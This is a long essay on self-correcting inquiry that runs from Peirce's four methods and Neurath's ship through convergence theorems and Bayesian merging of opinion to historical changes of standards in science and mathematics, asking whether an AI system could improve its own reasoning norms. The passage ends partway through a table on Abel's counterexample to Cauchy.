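# Self-correcting inquiry and AI systems that revise their own standards of reasoning

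## What does it mean for inquiry to correct its own standards?

Philosophers call a method of inquiry self-correcting when its continued use tends to find and remove the errors it produced earlier. Ordinary learning often works this way, as when a person's prediction fails and she changes her mind. It is much less clear whether a reasoner can correct her standards for telling good inferences from bad ones in the same way, since she has to use those standards to examine them. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century, and it now also matters to people who build artificial intelligence (AI).

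In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described an observer who sees a spinning copper disk come quickly to rest between the poles of a magnet and infers that every copper disk will do the same. The inference relies on a rule, which Peirce called a guiding principle, that what is true of one piece of copper is true of another. He added that such a rule would be much safer for copper than for brass. If the observer applied the rule to brass, her predictions would begin to fail, because brass is an alloy whose proportions of copper and zinc vary from piece to piece, so some disks would stop sooner than others.

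She can respond at different depths. She may give up only the belief that this disk would stop as fast as the last one. She may change her method and test several samples of an alloy before she generalises. Or she may ask why she trusted the rule, and realise that it had simply felt compelling and that she had taken the feeling as a mark of good reasoning. If she now judges rules by how reliably they lead from true premises to true conclusions, she has changed a standard of reasoning, that is, a norm by which she judges methods and arguments. Peirce held the same standard. He considered an inference valid if the habit behind it generally produces true conclusions from true premises, however strong or weak our impulse to accept the conclusion.

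These are roles that a claim can play, and one claim may play several of them (Peirce remarked that almost any fact may serve as a guiding principle). The distinction still matters, because failed predictions count against a rule only for someone whose standards include predictive accuracy. An observer who judged her rules purely by how natural they felt could see her predictions about the brass disks fail repeatedly and find no reason to change anything.

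### Peirce's four methods

In his essay, Peirce tried to compare whole ways of forming beliefs without assuming at the outset that science is the best. He began with the psychological claim that doubt is an uneasy state we struggle to escape, while belief is a calm one we wish to keep. He defined inquiry as the struggle to get from doubt to belief. Its sole object, he concluded, is to settle opinion, because a firm belief satisfies us whether or not it is true. He then asked which ways of settling opinion work.

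The simplest way of settling a belief is what Peirce called tenacity. A person picks an answer, repeats it to himself and turns away from whatever might disturb it. Peirce recalled a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend argued that Peirce was no specialist in economics, so bad arguments might deceive him, and that he already accepted free trade as the true doctrine and surely did not wish to believe something false. The friend was using the belief itself as a reason to avoid the evidence against it. Lock-in occurs when a process can no longer correct an early error, and the friend's advice would have caused it if free trade had been a mistake. Peirce thought that tenacity fails in practice because people live among others. Sooner or later the tenacious man notices that his neighbours think differently and that their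 opinions may be as good as his.

The method of authority applies the same policy to a whole community. A state or a church teaches the approved doctrine, keeps people ignorant of reasons to doubt it and punishes dissent. Peirce ranked this method far above tenacity and granted that some organised faiths had lasted for very long periods. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and some people will notice that people in other countries and centuries believed different things, and see that they hold their own doctrines only because of where and when they were born.

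What Peirce called the a priori method does without coercion. People talk freely and settle on whatever seems "agreeable to reason", which Peirce observed means whatever they are inclined to believe. Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that produce harmonious chords. Another man might prefer Kepler's scheme, which fitted the spheres to the regular solids, and under this method only inclination can decide between them. Peirce compared the result to the development of taste, which follows fashion, and said that metaphysics had swung between more material and more spiritual philosophies from the earliest times. This kind of change in standards, which does not track any improvement, is called drift. In Peirce's more personal example, a man whom no government has pressed either way consults his conscience and concludes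 that polygamy is licentious. Then he learns that the chief obstacle to the spread of Christianity in India has been a conviction that Christians treat women immorally. He sees that accident shapes moral sentiment too, and begins to suspect that his own choice was less free than it seemed.

Science, the fourth method, settles beliefs by what Peirce called an "external permanency", something that our thinking does not affect and that affects, or might affect, everyone. This gives science an external check, meaning a source of correction that does not depend on the standard being examined. Peirce thought that a person can therefore follow science wrongly and find out, which the other methods do not allow. If I adopt tenacity, whatever I think necessary for shutting out other influences is necessary, by the terms of the method. If a state suppresses heresy clumsily, the only test of its procedure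 is what the state thinks. The a priori reasoner is supposed to think as he is inclined to think, so he can hardly fail. A scientist, however, may follow bad rules of inference and discover this by investigating further, as the observer with the brass disks did. In later work, Peirce argued for the stronger thesis that induction pursued far enough corrects its own errors.

Peirce's prediction that the rival methods will collapse is a shaky claim about psychology. In *Why Should We Adopt the Scientific Method?*, Stefan Kappner discusses the philosopher Cheryl Misak's objection that a community that takes its beliefs from a guru or from astrological charts can agree to doubt whatever competent people doubt, and then judge all outsiders incompetent, so that contact with other opinions will not trouble it. Misak's remedy was to count only states of mind sensitive to evidence as genuine beliefs,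 which means that tenacity and authority never fix beliefs at all. Kappner reasonably rejects this. Peirce's own example of belief was the Assassins, who rushed to their deaths at their leader's command because they expected paradise, and anyone explaining their conduct has to say that they believed it. Still, Kappner agrees with Misak that Peirce's arguments do not rule out the other methods. The point about following a method wrongly survives the objection because it does not rest on psychology. Even if a community held a creed forever, the creed would give its members no way to find out that it was false.

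Peirce also saw a circularity in his own position. Science presupposes that there are real things independent of our opinions, so a scientist cannot use the scientific method to prove that there are. He replied, among other things, that practicing science never leads people to doubt its method, whereas practicing the other methods does lead people to doubt them, and that science has had great success in settling opinion. He offered this only to explain why he did not doubt the method, and he invited anyone with a living doubt to consider the matter. Had he offered it as proof, it would have been self-vindication, which means counting a method's own outputs as evidence that the method is reliable.

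### Doubting without doubting everything

The phrase "living doubt" is central to Peirce's view. He was a fallibilist, meaning he thought any of our beliefs may be mistaken. In the sense needed here, fallibilism also applies to our standards. A fallibilist need not doubt everything at once, as Descartes had tried to do, and Peirce dismissed such exercises as "paper" doubts. As Kenneth Boyd explains in *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*, Peirce's inquirer relies on the beliefs she already has until something surprises her. Peirce compared science to walking on a bog, because it has no bedrock of fact and we can say only that the ground holds for the present.

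The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that Peirce's position was inconsistent. It is logically possible for a tossed coin to fly off towards Alpha Centauri, but nobody tossing a coin takes this seriously, because what we know about coins rules it out. If fallibilism requires us to treat every logical possibility as a serious one, our knowledge of coins rules out nothing and inquiry has nowhere to start. Levi dropped that requirement but kept all beliefs open to revision. Boyd tries instead to keep Peirce consistent by holding that one norm governs all inquiry and that the differences between practical and scientific inquiry are only descriptive. Levi's view is more useful for revising standards, because it lets a reasoner rely fully on a standard today and still give it up later if there is a specific reason to.

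### Neurath's ship

The best-known image of this situation comes from Otto Neurath, an Austrian social scientist and a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists. His colleague Rudolf Carnap had suggested that science rests on protocol sentences, reports of observation that need no verification. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), Neurath replied with an imaginary scholar called Kalon, who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand he writes that he saw only a table in the room, and with his right that he saw only a bird there at the same moment. Science cannot keep both reports, so even a report of observation may have to be discarded, and no class of sentences offers a secure starting point. "We are like sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea," Neurath wrote, never able to take it apart in dry dock and rebuild it from the best materials.

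He also used a less famous picture, of a sorting machine. Accepted laws and factual sentences mesh its gears, people throw in new protocol sentences, and a bell rings when there is a contradiction. Someone must then either replace the offending sentence or rebuild the machine. Neurath gave no rule for choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he thought that logic and evidence don't settle such choices, so scientists have to decide, constrained by the claims and standards they have inherited. Those standards are stable for a while but can also change.

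So Neurath denied that knowledge has a fixed foundation, but he did not claim that the crew can replace every plank at once. *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, by Jure Zovko and Ivana Renić (2024), traces the image from a 1913 paper on war economics to a 1944 work on the social sciences. In the 1921 version, sailors who remove a beam must replace it immediately, using the rest of the ship as support, and in this way they can gradually rebuild the ship entirely. The sailors of 1944 turn a clumsy, roundish vessel into a more fishlike one, using drifting timber as well as the old wood, so they have outside material and apparently some idea of a better hull. But Neurath did not promise them overall improvement, and in the 1932 passage he warned that a crew who reduce vagueness in one place may well increase it in another.

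The American philosopher W. V. Quine made Neurath's ship famous among English-speaking philosophers. He was using the image by 1953, and he put Neurath's German sentence at the front of *Word and Object* (1960). Quine thought that the philosopher and the scientist were in the same boat, and that no one could stand outside all of our beliefs to inspect them. "There is no such cosmic exile," he wrote in the book, in a sentence quoted in *Willard V. Quine on Objectivity*. Sander Verhaegh, in *Boarding Neurath's Boat*, finds two separate commitments in this position: a rejection of any standpoint independent of science, and a provisional acceptance of our best inherited theories and methods. A sceptic could share the first commitment without the second, so the lack of an outside standpoint is not in itself a reason to trust those theories and methods. Quine's reason for trusting them came from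 science itself, which he took to be our best systematic account of what our senses deliver. He knew this was circular but did not mind, because he thought every justification has to start from within our existing beliefs.

Zovko and Renić object to the image of rebuilding a ship at sea. They point out that crews replace planks in a dock and that a ship missing a plank at sea will sink, and they argue that Neurath and Quine, as self-declared empiricists, should not have chosen an image that ignores the experience of sailors. As an argument about knowledge this is weak, because an image can be wrong about shipbuilding and right about reasoning. Neurath's 1921 version, in which a new beam replaces the one removed, also partly answers the worry about sinking. Their better argument is against Neurath's 1937 claim that discussion can determine only whether a larger or smaller number of scientists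 and other people accept a statement, with no unalterable standard of truth behind their acceptance. If what the scientific circle accepts as reasonable is thereby reasonable, they object, the circle has made itself the judge of its own standards. They also think that Quine leaves out the experienced person who has to judge complicated cases.

This has some merit. Observations do come in from outside the ship, but Neurath lets the crew discard any of them, so a stubborn crew could discard every report of a leak. The German philosopher Paul Lorenzen, whom Zovko and Renić quote with sympathy, wrote that our ancestors could swim and built the first raft from what wood they had. To understand our own thinking, he argued, we should imagine ourselves back in the water and reconstruct the practical steps by which swimmers could have built a boat. His proposal gives practice a larger role than Quine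 did, but it still leaves open how a swimmer or a sailor can tell a good repair from a bad one.

One common answer is that inquiry corrects its standards by bringing general principles and judgments about particular cases into agreement. When the two clash, a person adjusts whichever seems less secure, and she continues until they agree. Philosophers call the resulting state reflective equilibrium. Someone who believes that promises always bind, but also judges that a doctor may break a lunch appointment to save a life, will probably amend the principle. This procedure suits inquiry that revises its own standards because it needs no fixed starting point. Critics reply that a set of errors can fit together too. Peirce's man with the clear conscience about marriage, for example, might well have been in equilibrium before he heard about India.

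### Why philosophy is the hard case

In much of science and engineering, an inquirer with bad standards runs into trouble fairly soon, as when a bridge sags. Peirce thought that even an able reasoner will often lose his way if experience does not continually check his results, and compared him to a ship on the open sea with nobody aboard who understands navigation. Philosophy is often in this position. Peirce mentioned the doctrine that people only ever act selfishly, which he said rested on no fact in the world but had won wide acceptance as the only reasonable theory. It is hard to say what could refute it, since its defender can answer an example of generosity by saying that the giver enjoyed giving. Whether that answer explains the generosity or merely evades the objection depends on what one counts as a good explanation, so the disagreement moves from the belief to the standard, where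 there is even less to test against.

Quine would deny that philosophy is so cut off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he held philosophy to the same standards of evidence as every other attempt at knowledge, the ones most explicit in the natural sciences. He considered even empiricism a scientific finding. As far as we can tell, information about the world reaches us only through the senses, but research could in principle overturn this. Hilary Putnam, whom Zovko and Renić cite against Quine, thought that positivism had a conception of rationality "so narrow as to exclude the very activity of producing that conception". The two disagree about whether ordinary evidence can settle what good reasoning is. Quine's view would let philosophy use the external checks that science already has. If Putnam is right, at least some standards need another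 kind of argument, which we have no agreed way of evaluating. Deciding between them is a problem in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and which of its methods work. The computer engineer Wei Dai has urged people who work on AI to consider this subject.

An AI system learns its first norms of reasoning from the text and feedback its developers train it on, and some of those norms are bound to be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. Could such a system bootstrap, using its imperfect standards to reach better ones, in philosophy as well as in fields where experiments can test its conclusions? Or would it drift, or lock in its initial mistakes?

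## When is a method guaranteed to correct its errors?

Peirce believed that induction comes with a guarantee against permanent error. He imagined an ancient Greek who had seen the tide rise a few times, guessed that it would rise every half-day forever, and accepted the guess provisionally after his predictions came true. The Greek may be wrong, but he has used a method that, "persisted in, must eventually correct any error that it leads us into." Hanti Lin, in *Convergence to the Truth*, emphasizes the word "must". Peirce meant that the method works in every world compatible with what the inquirer does not currently doubt, not just that it happens to work in ours. She can therefore check the guarantee before she knows which of those worlds she lives in. This would be very useful to someone trying to bootstrap, because she would not need true beliefs to start with.

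### Peirce's proof and Laudan's charge

Peirce's self-correcting thesis holds that the methods of science are justified because they correct their own errors. At first he claimed this only for induction, but *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)* (Nikolaos Bakalis, 2010) shows that by 1898 Peirce was crediting every type of inquiry with a "vital power of self-correction".

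His proof covered much less. Suppose an urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. We repeatedly draw a ball, note its colour and put it back, then use the proportion of white balls in the sample as our estimate for the urn. If the draws are independent, then by the law of large numbers a big enough sample will very probably bring the estimate as close to the truth as we like. About 400 draws give at least a 95 percent chance of coming within five percentage points, whatever the true proportion is.

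The philosopher of science Larry Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, thought that Peirce had replaced an interesting claim with a dull one. Laudan traced the older claim to eighteenth-century writers such as David Hartley, who compared scientific reasoning to arithmetic procedures that reach an answer by correcting a guess. Suppose we want a number that makes 15 when we add a quarter of it to itself. If we guess 4, the sum is 5, which is a third of what we wanted, so we triple the guess and get 12, which is right. The procedure both exposes the error and supplies the replacement. According to Andrew Lugg (1984), in *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, Laudan found that thinkers who had returned to speculating about unobservable things were looking for a logic of discovery that would correct itself in this way.

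Estimating a proportion has both features, since the next estimate automatically replaces the last one. Most of science lacks this automatic replacement. Chemists who found that metals gain weight when heated in air had a reason to doubt that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, but that finding did not give them the oxygen theory. In a passage that Bakalis quotes, Laudan complains that Peirce failed to find a general solution, proved the thesis only for quantitative induction, and then acted as if he had proved it for the rest. A weaker version of the thesis would require only that scientists can tell whether a proposed alternative is closer to the truth than the theory they have rejected, though someone would still have to propose the alternative.

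Bakalis defends Peirce by pointing out that Peirce never expected induction to work alone. Abduction, the forming of explanatory hypotheses, supplies the candidates that induction tests. Peirce thought that the human mind has a natural affinity with the laws of nature, because scientists have tended to find nearly the right hypothesis after dozens of guesses when trillions were possible. This argument is weak because we count those guesses as nearly right on the basis of our present theories, which brings it close to self-vindication. Bakalis himself thinks Peirce was right that science gradually corrects its errors, but that his account of how it converges on the truth is faulty.

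### Mayo's reply: severe tests

In *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, Deborah Mayo (2005) argues that critics have misunderstood what Peirce meant by self-correction. For him, induction was experimental testing, and a good test would probably have exposed an error if there had been one. On Mayo's definition, a hypothesis passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced worse agreement if the hypothesis were false.

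She gives the example of a person who weighs himself on ten well-calibrated scales, all of which show no change since last month. He concludes that he has not gained weight. His conclusion is reasonable because ten such scales would hardly ever all miss a real gain, not because more weighings would bring his average closer to the exact figure. So the "long run" that matters is how often the same ten weighings would mislead people in imagined repetitions, and he does not have to wait for those repetitions to happen.

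This reading can distinguish good studies from bad ones in cases where convergence can't. In the second part of the paper, Mayo imagines researchers who want to show that hormone replacement therapy benefits women. They look through 20 factors, pick one on which treated women did strikingly better, such as memory, and find a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If they had chosen memory in advance, a useless therapy would have had a 5 percent chance of producing such a result. Searching 20 factors raises the chance of at least one such result to about 64 percent (one minus 0.95 to the twentieth power). With enough new data, both studies would eventually reach the right answer, but only the one that chose memory in advance provides much evidence now.

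Mayo also takes seriously Peirce's remark that induction "even corrects its premises". A statistician building a mortality table from a census will notice that far more men report being 21 than 20, although people elsewhere in the table favour round numbers. Knowing that the young like to seem older, she can estimate how many of the supposed 21-year-olds are really 20, and her corrected figures will be more accurate than the original reports. Statisticians can check the assumptions behind a test in the same way. In Mayo's *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), the philosopher Wesley Salmon explains that he and his colleagues had avoided relying on a statistical model of coin tosses because they thought any justification of it would be circular. Mayo replies that statisticians can deliberately spoil a known random process, develop tests that would very probably detect the damage,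 and then use those tests on a process they are unsure of. This avoids circularity because the test for randomness does not depend on the estimate that randomness is supposed to support.

She has a good answer to the charge that only the estimation of proportions corrects itself. Researchers who suspected a protein called PrP of causing certain brain diseases worried that they were wrong when they found it in healthy cells too. They bred mice without it, and none of these mice could catch the disease, while mice that had the protein restored could catch it again. The experiment didn't estimate a proportion, but it would have revealed the researchers' error if PrP had been irrelevant.

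Laudan's demand for a better replacement is harder to meet. Experiments on the mice showed that the protein was needed, but somebody still had to propose that misfolded copies of it make normal ones misfold. A test is also severe only relative to the mistakes it can catch. Scientists learn about those mistakes by building up what Mayo calls a repertoire of errors, so a mistake that nobody has imagined may go undetected by every test. She accepts something like this when she recasts the problem of induction as finding out which fields have methods with controlled error rates. This is discouraging for philosophy, since nobody knows how to calculate how often a thought experiment misleads people.

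### The straight rule and its rivals

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, wanted a guarantee that required even fewer assumptions than Peirce's urn example. He did not assume that the draws were independent or that any particular statistical model was correct. His rule, known as the straight rule, applies to an endless series of events. If m of the first n events have some property, the rule's estimate of that property's limiting frequency (its proportion in the long run) is m/n.

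Suppose there is a limiting frequency, p. The rule's estimates are the values of m/n, so by the definition of a limit, for any margin we choose there is a point in the series after which the estimates always stay within that margin of p. If there is no limiting frequency, no method could have found one, so the inquirer has lost nothing by trying the rule.

But the same argument works for countless other rules. Let c(n) be any quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows, and let the estimate be m/n + c(n). Its distance from p is at most the distance between m/n and p plus the size of c(n). Both go to zero, so the new rule converges whenever the straight rule does. For example, let c(n) be 30/n, with estimates capped at 1. This rule gives 0.80 after 50 heads in 100 tosses, 0.53 after 500 in 1,000, and 0.5003 after 50,000 in 100,000. If c(n) were instead 0.3 for the first trillion tosses and zero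 afterwards, the rule would still converge, although the improvement would come too late for anyone alive at the start to see it.

Reichenbach knew about these rivals and preferred the straight rule for its simplicity. Salmon, his former student, objected that this kind of simplicity can choose only between equivalent descriptions, and two rules that give estimates of 0.50 and 0.80 from the same evidence are not equivalent. He tried to exclude the rivals by requiring the estimated frequencies of the possible outcomes to sum to 1. Adding 0.3 to the frequencies of both heads and tails violates this requirement, because the estimates then sum to 1.6. But adding 0.3 for heads and subtracting it for tails does not, so Salmon also required that estimates not depend on the words we choose to describe the outcomes. Neither requirement follows from convergence. Rudolf Carnap had drawn the natural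 conclusion in 1945 that a condition on the long run does not determine what to believe now.

### Reaching the truth without knowing it

The reply to Carnap came from a more general theory of learning, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold in the 1960s. Gold imagined a learner who hears sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. She identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite number of guesses, every further guess is the same correct grammar. This definition sets no limit on how many guesses that takes and doesn't require that she be able to tell when it has happened.

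The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. Her bold method is to say yes after the first black raven and keep saying yes unless she sees a raven of another colour. If all the ravens she will ever observe are black, she is right from the start. If not, she becomes right when she sees the exception. A sceptic who refuses to go beyond the evidence never makes a false claim, but if all the ravens are black he never answers the question. The ornithologist is certain to end up with the right answer, but no bell tolls when she reaches it, as William James put it. As long as she has seen only black ravens, she cannot be certain that her answer is right.

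So far this has the same weakness as the straight rule, since she could say anything about the first thousand ravens and still converge. Lin describes how philosophers following Putnam partly fixed this by also requiring stability, which means that a method never abandons the truth once it has reached it. Suppose our ornithologist has seen only black ravens and concludes that not all ravens are black. She might be right, because an exception could appear at any later point. If she is right, she must keep that conclusion until the exception appears, or her method isn't stable. Since the exception could take arbitrarily long to appear, she has to keep the conclusion through any run of black ravens, and if all ravens are black she will never discover it. Requiring both stability and convergence therefore limits what she can say in the short run, because she can never draw this conclusion while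 every raven she has seen is black.

The rule is not very demanding, though. An ornithologist who suspends judgment until she has seen a million black ravens is also stable and convergent, so the argument rules out inferences in the wrong direction but doesn't determine when she should make one in the right direction. Lin's general principle is that a good method must meet the highest standard of convergence that the problem allows. In the urn problem, for instance, no method can guarantee that it will settle on the exact proportion, so an inquirer must accept a high probability of getting close.

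Background assumptions can determine whether any method is guaranteed to converge to the truth in the limit. Suppose we know that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite set of observations refutes either claim, because the other birds could all be exceptions. An inquirer can still converge to the truth, for example by switching sides whenever more than 70 percent of the swans observed so far go against her current view. According to the encyclopedia, when there are countably many rival hypotheses, some method identifies the true one in the limit if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to saying that at least one claim on a list is true. The list may be endless, but evidence must eventually refute each claim on it that is false. For example, "all but finitely many swans are white" is equivalent to "no swan is black, or at most one is,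 or at most two are" and so on. If we drop the assumption that one of the two original claims is true, and simply ask whether all but finitely many swans are white, the condition fails and no method is guaranteed to find the answer, even in the limit.

Gold found a similar limit for languages. In his example, a learner hears only correct sentences from a language that may be any finite set of sentences or one particular infinite language containing them all. If she can identify every finite language, she must at some point guess that the sentences heard so far are all there are. Her teacher can wait for that guess, add another sentence, and keep doing this through the whole infinite language, so she never stops changing her guess. If someone also tells her which sentences are incorrect, she can eventually identify the language. She guesses the infinite language until she learns that one of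 its sentences is incorrect, and then guesses the finite set of sentences known to be correct.

### A sequence that defeats the rule

Carnap hoped to find a formula for how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. In a reply published in 1963, Putnam showed that no such formula a computer could calculate would succeed on every pattern a computer could generate.

The simplest form of the argument concerns a rule that takes a finite string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. Starting from the empty string, we can build a sequence by repeatedly adding the opposite of the digit the rule predicts, so the rule is wrong about every digit. Since a computer can run the rule, it can also generate the sequence, which therefore follows a definite pattern that the rule can never learn. If the rule gives probabilities, we add 0 whenever it gives 1 at least as high a probability as 0,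 and otherwise we add 1.

The resulting sequence can be simple. For example, suppose the rule is "predict whichever digit has been more common so far, and predict 1 if there is a tie". The construction then gives the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... We could patch the rule to check for alternation first, but the patched rule is also computable, so the same construction produces a sequence on which it gets every digit wrong.

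A method that listed every computer program and always predicted with the first one that fit the data would eventually reach the right program, because there are only countably many. However, some programs run forever without producing their next digit, and no program can identify all of these in advance. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the same decade, gives some weight to every program at once and learns every computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out. Later work on logical induction keeps to computable methods and lowers the standard of success. Putnam pointed out that scientists do not work from a complete list. They keep a hypothesis until the data refute it and then turn to the next one that somebody has suggested, which leads to the truth provided that somebody eventually suggests the true hypothesis. Laudan said Peirce had not shown that science meets this condition.

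### When opinions merge

Bayesians represent degrees of belief as probabilities. To learn from data, they multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescale the results to sum to one. Peirce disliked the approach because he thought subjective probabilities expressed "nothing but the conformity of a new suggestion to our prepossessions". Bayesians usually reply that enough data will bring people with different priors into agreement.

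Suppose three people are estimating the chance that a coin lands heads. Ann and Bob have Beta(a, b) priors, for which the estimate after m heads in n tosses is (a + m)/(a + b + n). Ann has Beta(1,1), which gives equal weight to all values between 0 and 1. Bob has Beta(20,1) and begins almost sure that the coin favours heads. Carl is certain that the chance is at least 0.6 and gives equal weight to all values from 0.6 to 1.

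| | Before any tosses | 50 heads in 100 | 500 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bob, Beta(20,1) | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Carl, nothing below 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Bob's mistake fades because his prior counts for about as much as 21 tosses. Carl's never will. He gave probability zero to every value below 0.6, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so further tosses only push his estimate towards 0.6 and make him more confident of it. This is lock-in, and it happens although he follows the rules of probability perfectly. (Ann and Bob also give probability zero to the exact value 0.5, as anyone with a smooth prior does. They recover because they give some probability to every interval around it.)

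Joseph Doob proved a general theorem of this kind in 1949. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian considering a hypothesis about an endless stream of observations must assign probability one to her opinion converging to certainty in the hypothesis if it is true and in its negation if it is false. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about disagreement. If two people agree about which events have probability zero and see the same data, each is certain that their forecasts of the whole future will become as close as you like. Ann and Bob meet this condition, but Carl does not. He is certain that Ann's forecasts will converge to his, while Ann gives a 60 percent chance that they will never agree.

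### Belot's objection

In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that these theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians because they imply that Bayesians must be certain of their own success. He called this vice "orgulity", an old word for pride.

The question about swans shows what worried him. A Bayesian asks whether all but finitely many swans are white, with no assumption about the alternative. She is open-minded in the sense that, whatever she has seen so far, a long enough run of white swans would raise her probability above one half and some other run would bring it down again. Suppose a stream shows her white swans until her probability passes one half, then a run including black ones that brings it back down, then white ones again, without end. Black swans keep appearing, so the hypothesis is false, but she keeps returning to it. Any finite beginning can be continued into a stream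 on which she fails in this way, and in a standard topological sense of size, such streams make up almost all possible streams. Yet she gives the set of all of them probability zero.

Every method fails on some streams here, as the learning theorists' condition implies, so Belot objects to the Bayesian's certainty rather than her failure. Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues replied in 2018 that his topological measure of size is a poor guide to what anyone should expect. By that measure, almost every endless sequence of coin tosses has a frequency of heads that swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Anyone who used the measure as a guide would have to be sure that an ordinary coin has no limiting frequency. Adam Elga had pointed out in 2016 that the theorems assume countable additivity, the principle that the probability that one of an endless list of exclusive possibilities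 is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this principle, and they can doubt that they will converge. Simon Huttegger argued that most of the worry disappears when we consider large but finite amounts of data, which are all that anyone ever has.

The first of these replies seems right about the topology, but Belot's conclusion does not depend on that point. Carl is as certain as Ann that he will converge on the truth about the coin, and he is wrong. Doob's theorem therefore gives a Bayesian no evidence that her prior is good, since someone with a terrible prior can cite it too. Lin describes a stricter requirement that the statistician David Freedman proposed in 1963. A prior must lead to the truth with high chance in every world that the background assumptions allow, whatever probability the prior assigns to those worlds. Carl's prior fails this test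 if the background assumptions allow a fair coin. This test is better because it does not use a prior's own probabilities to evaluate that prior, although somebody still has to choose the background assumptions.

### What the theorems hold fixed

All of these results concern a reasoner whose question stays the same and whose opinions do not affect the source of her evidence. Real inquirers often influence what evidence they get. A doctor who gives up on a drug after three bad outcomes collects no more data about it, so if the drug is good she may never find out, even if she started with a sensible prior. Two people can also watch the same events and record different data, and someone with a self-sealing belief system may record nothing that counts against it.

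The list of possible answers stays fixed too, and the guarantee can depend entirely on what is in it. The philosopher Clark Glymour asked whether psychologists could work out how the mind divides into modules by observing which abilities people lose after brain damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that no amount of such evidence would distinguish between some of the possible arrangements. Jeffrey Bub then showed that a reliable method exists if we accept certain restrictions on how modules connect. Psychologists might disagree about whether to accept these restrictions, and they cannot use Bub's theorem to decide.

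Finally, a guarantee requires a definition of success. Machine learning theorists often define success as finding the most accurate predictor among those under consideration, whereas Peirce wanted the truth. Physicists looking for conservation laws may have to choose between a theory with fewer laws and one with fewer unseen particles. A reasoner who revises her standards changes her definition of success, and a proof that she will reach her old goal does not show whether the new one is better. The observer of the brass disks, who judged rules by how natural they felt, could have a mathematical guarantee of converging on the most natural-feeling rule about brass.

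## How have science and mathematics changed their standards?

The convergence theorems assume that the definition of success stays the same, but scientists and mathematicians have changed theirs several times. For each change, we can ask what the old standard was, what exposed its fault, and what replaced it. It also matters whether someone who still held the old standard could have seen the fault, because only then could people have used that standard to help correct it.

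### Newton's rule against hypotheses

Isaac Newton wrote in 1713 that he had not found the cause of gravity and would not invent one. He called anything that could not be deduced from the phenomena a hypothesis, and said that hypotheses had no place in experimental philosophy. Many of his eighteenth-century followers made this a rule for all of science. They held that a respectable theory should generalise from observations and not appeal to things that nobody could observe.

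In *Science and Hypothesis* (1981) and *Science and Values* (1984), Larry Laudan described how Newton's rule lost influence. By the middle of the eighteenth century, researchers were explaining electricity, heat and the action of nerves by fluids too fine to detect. David Hartley explained sensation by vibrations in the nerves, aided by an ether. Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by invisible particles that strike bodies from all sides and push them together. Critics such as the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid replied that nobody had shown Hartley's ether to exist, which was enough to dismiss the theory under Newton's rule. Hartley and Le Sage kept their theories and rejected the rule, arguing that a hypothesis about unobservable things can be accepted if its consequences agree with what we observe.

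This was too lenient, because someone with enough ingenuity can make many incompatible hypotheses fit the same known facts. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell and others asked for more. A good hypothesis should also predict facts of a kind that its author did not use in constructing it. The standard example comes from the wave theory of light. When Augustin Fresnel entered the theory for a French prize in 1818, one of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disk. François Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot. (The philosopher John Worrall has since pointed out that the judges' report gave the spot no special weight compared with Fresnel's other results.)

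A strict Newtonian wanted science to find the causes of things, and he could have noticed that his rule kept it from considering many possible causes. Newton himself had speculated about an ether in his *Opticks*. But nothing forced Newtonians to abandon the rule, since they could always say that the cause of light was still unknown. So the change came mainly from a change of aims, as scientists came to value deep explanations enough to accept less direct evidence for them. Peter Achinstein, in *Particles and Waves* (1991), thinks Laudan exaggerated the break, because the wave theorists still followed part of the old standard when they argued inductively from observations and tried to eliminate the particle theory.

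### Cauchy's theorem and its exception

Mathematicians cannot blame a bad measurement when a theorem fails. In his *Cours d'analyse* of 1821, Augustin-Louis Cauchy promised the rigour of geometry and rejected the habit of trusting algebraic formulas wherever they led. He then claimed to prove that if every term of a convergent series is a continuous function, the sum is continuous too. In 1826 the young Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel remarked in a footnote that the theorem seemed to have exceptions, and gave this one:

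sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − (sin 4x)/4 + …

Every term of the series is a smooth wave, but the sum jumps at π. Between −π and π the series adds up to x/2, so the sum climbs towards π/2 as x approaches π. At π itself every term is zero, so the sum is zero. Just past π, the sum starts again near −π/2.

Cauchy had split the sum into its first n terms and a remainder. If x moves very slightly, the sum of the first n terms changes very little, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The remainders at the old and new points are also tiny if n is large enough. He concluded that the whole sum changes very little. The argument fails because an n large enough to make the remainder tiny at one point may be much too small at a nearby point, as the partial sums of Abel's series just below π show.

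| Distance below π | True sum | Sum of 100 terms | Sum of 10,000 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.52 |
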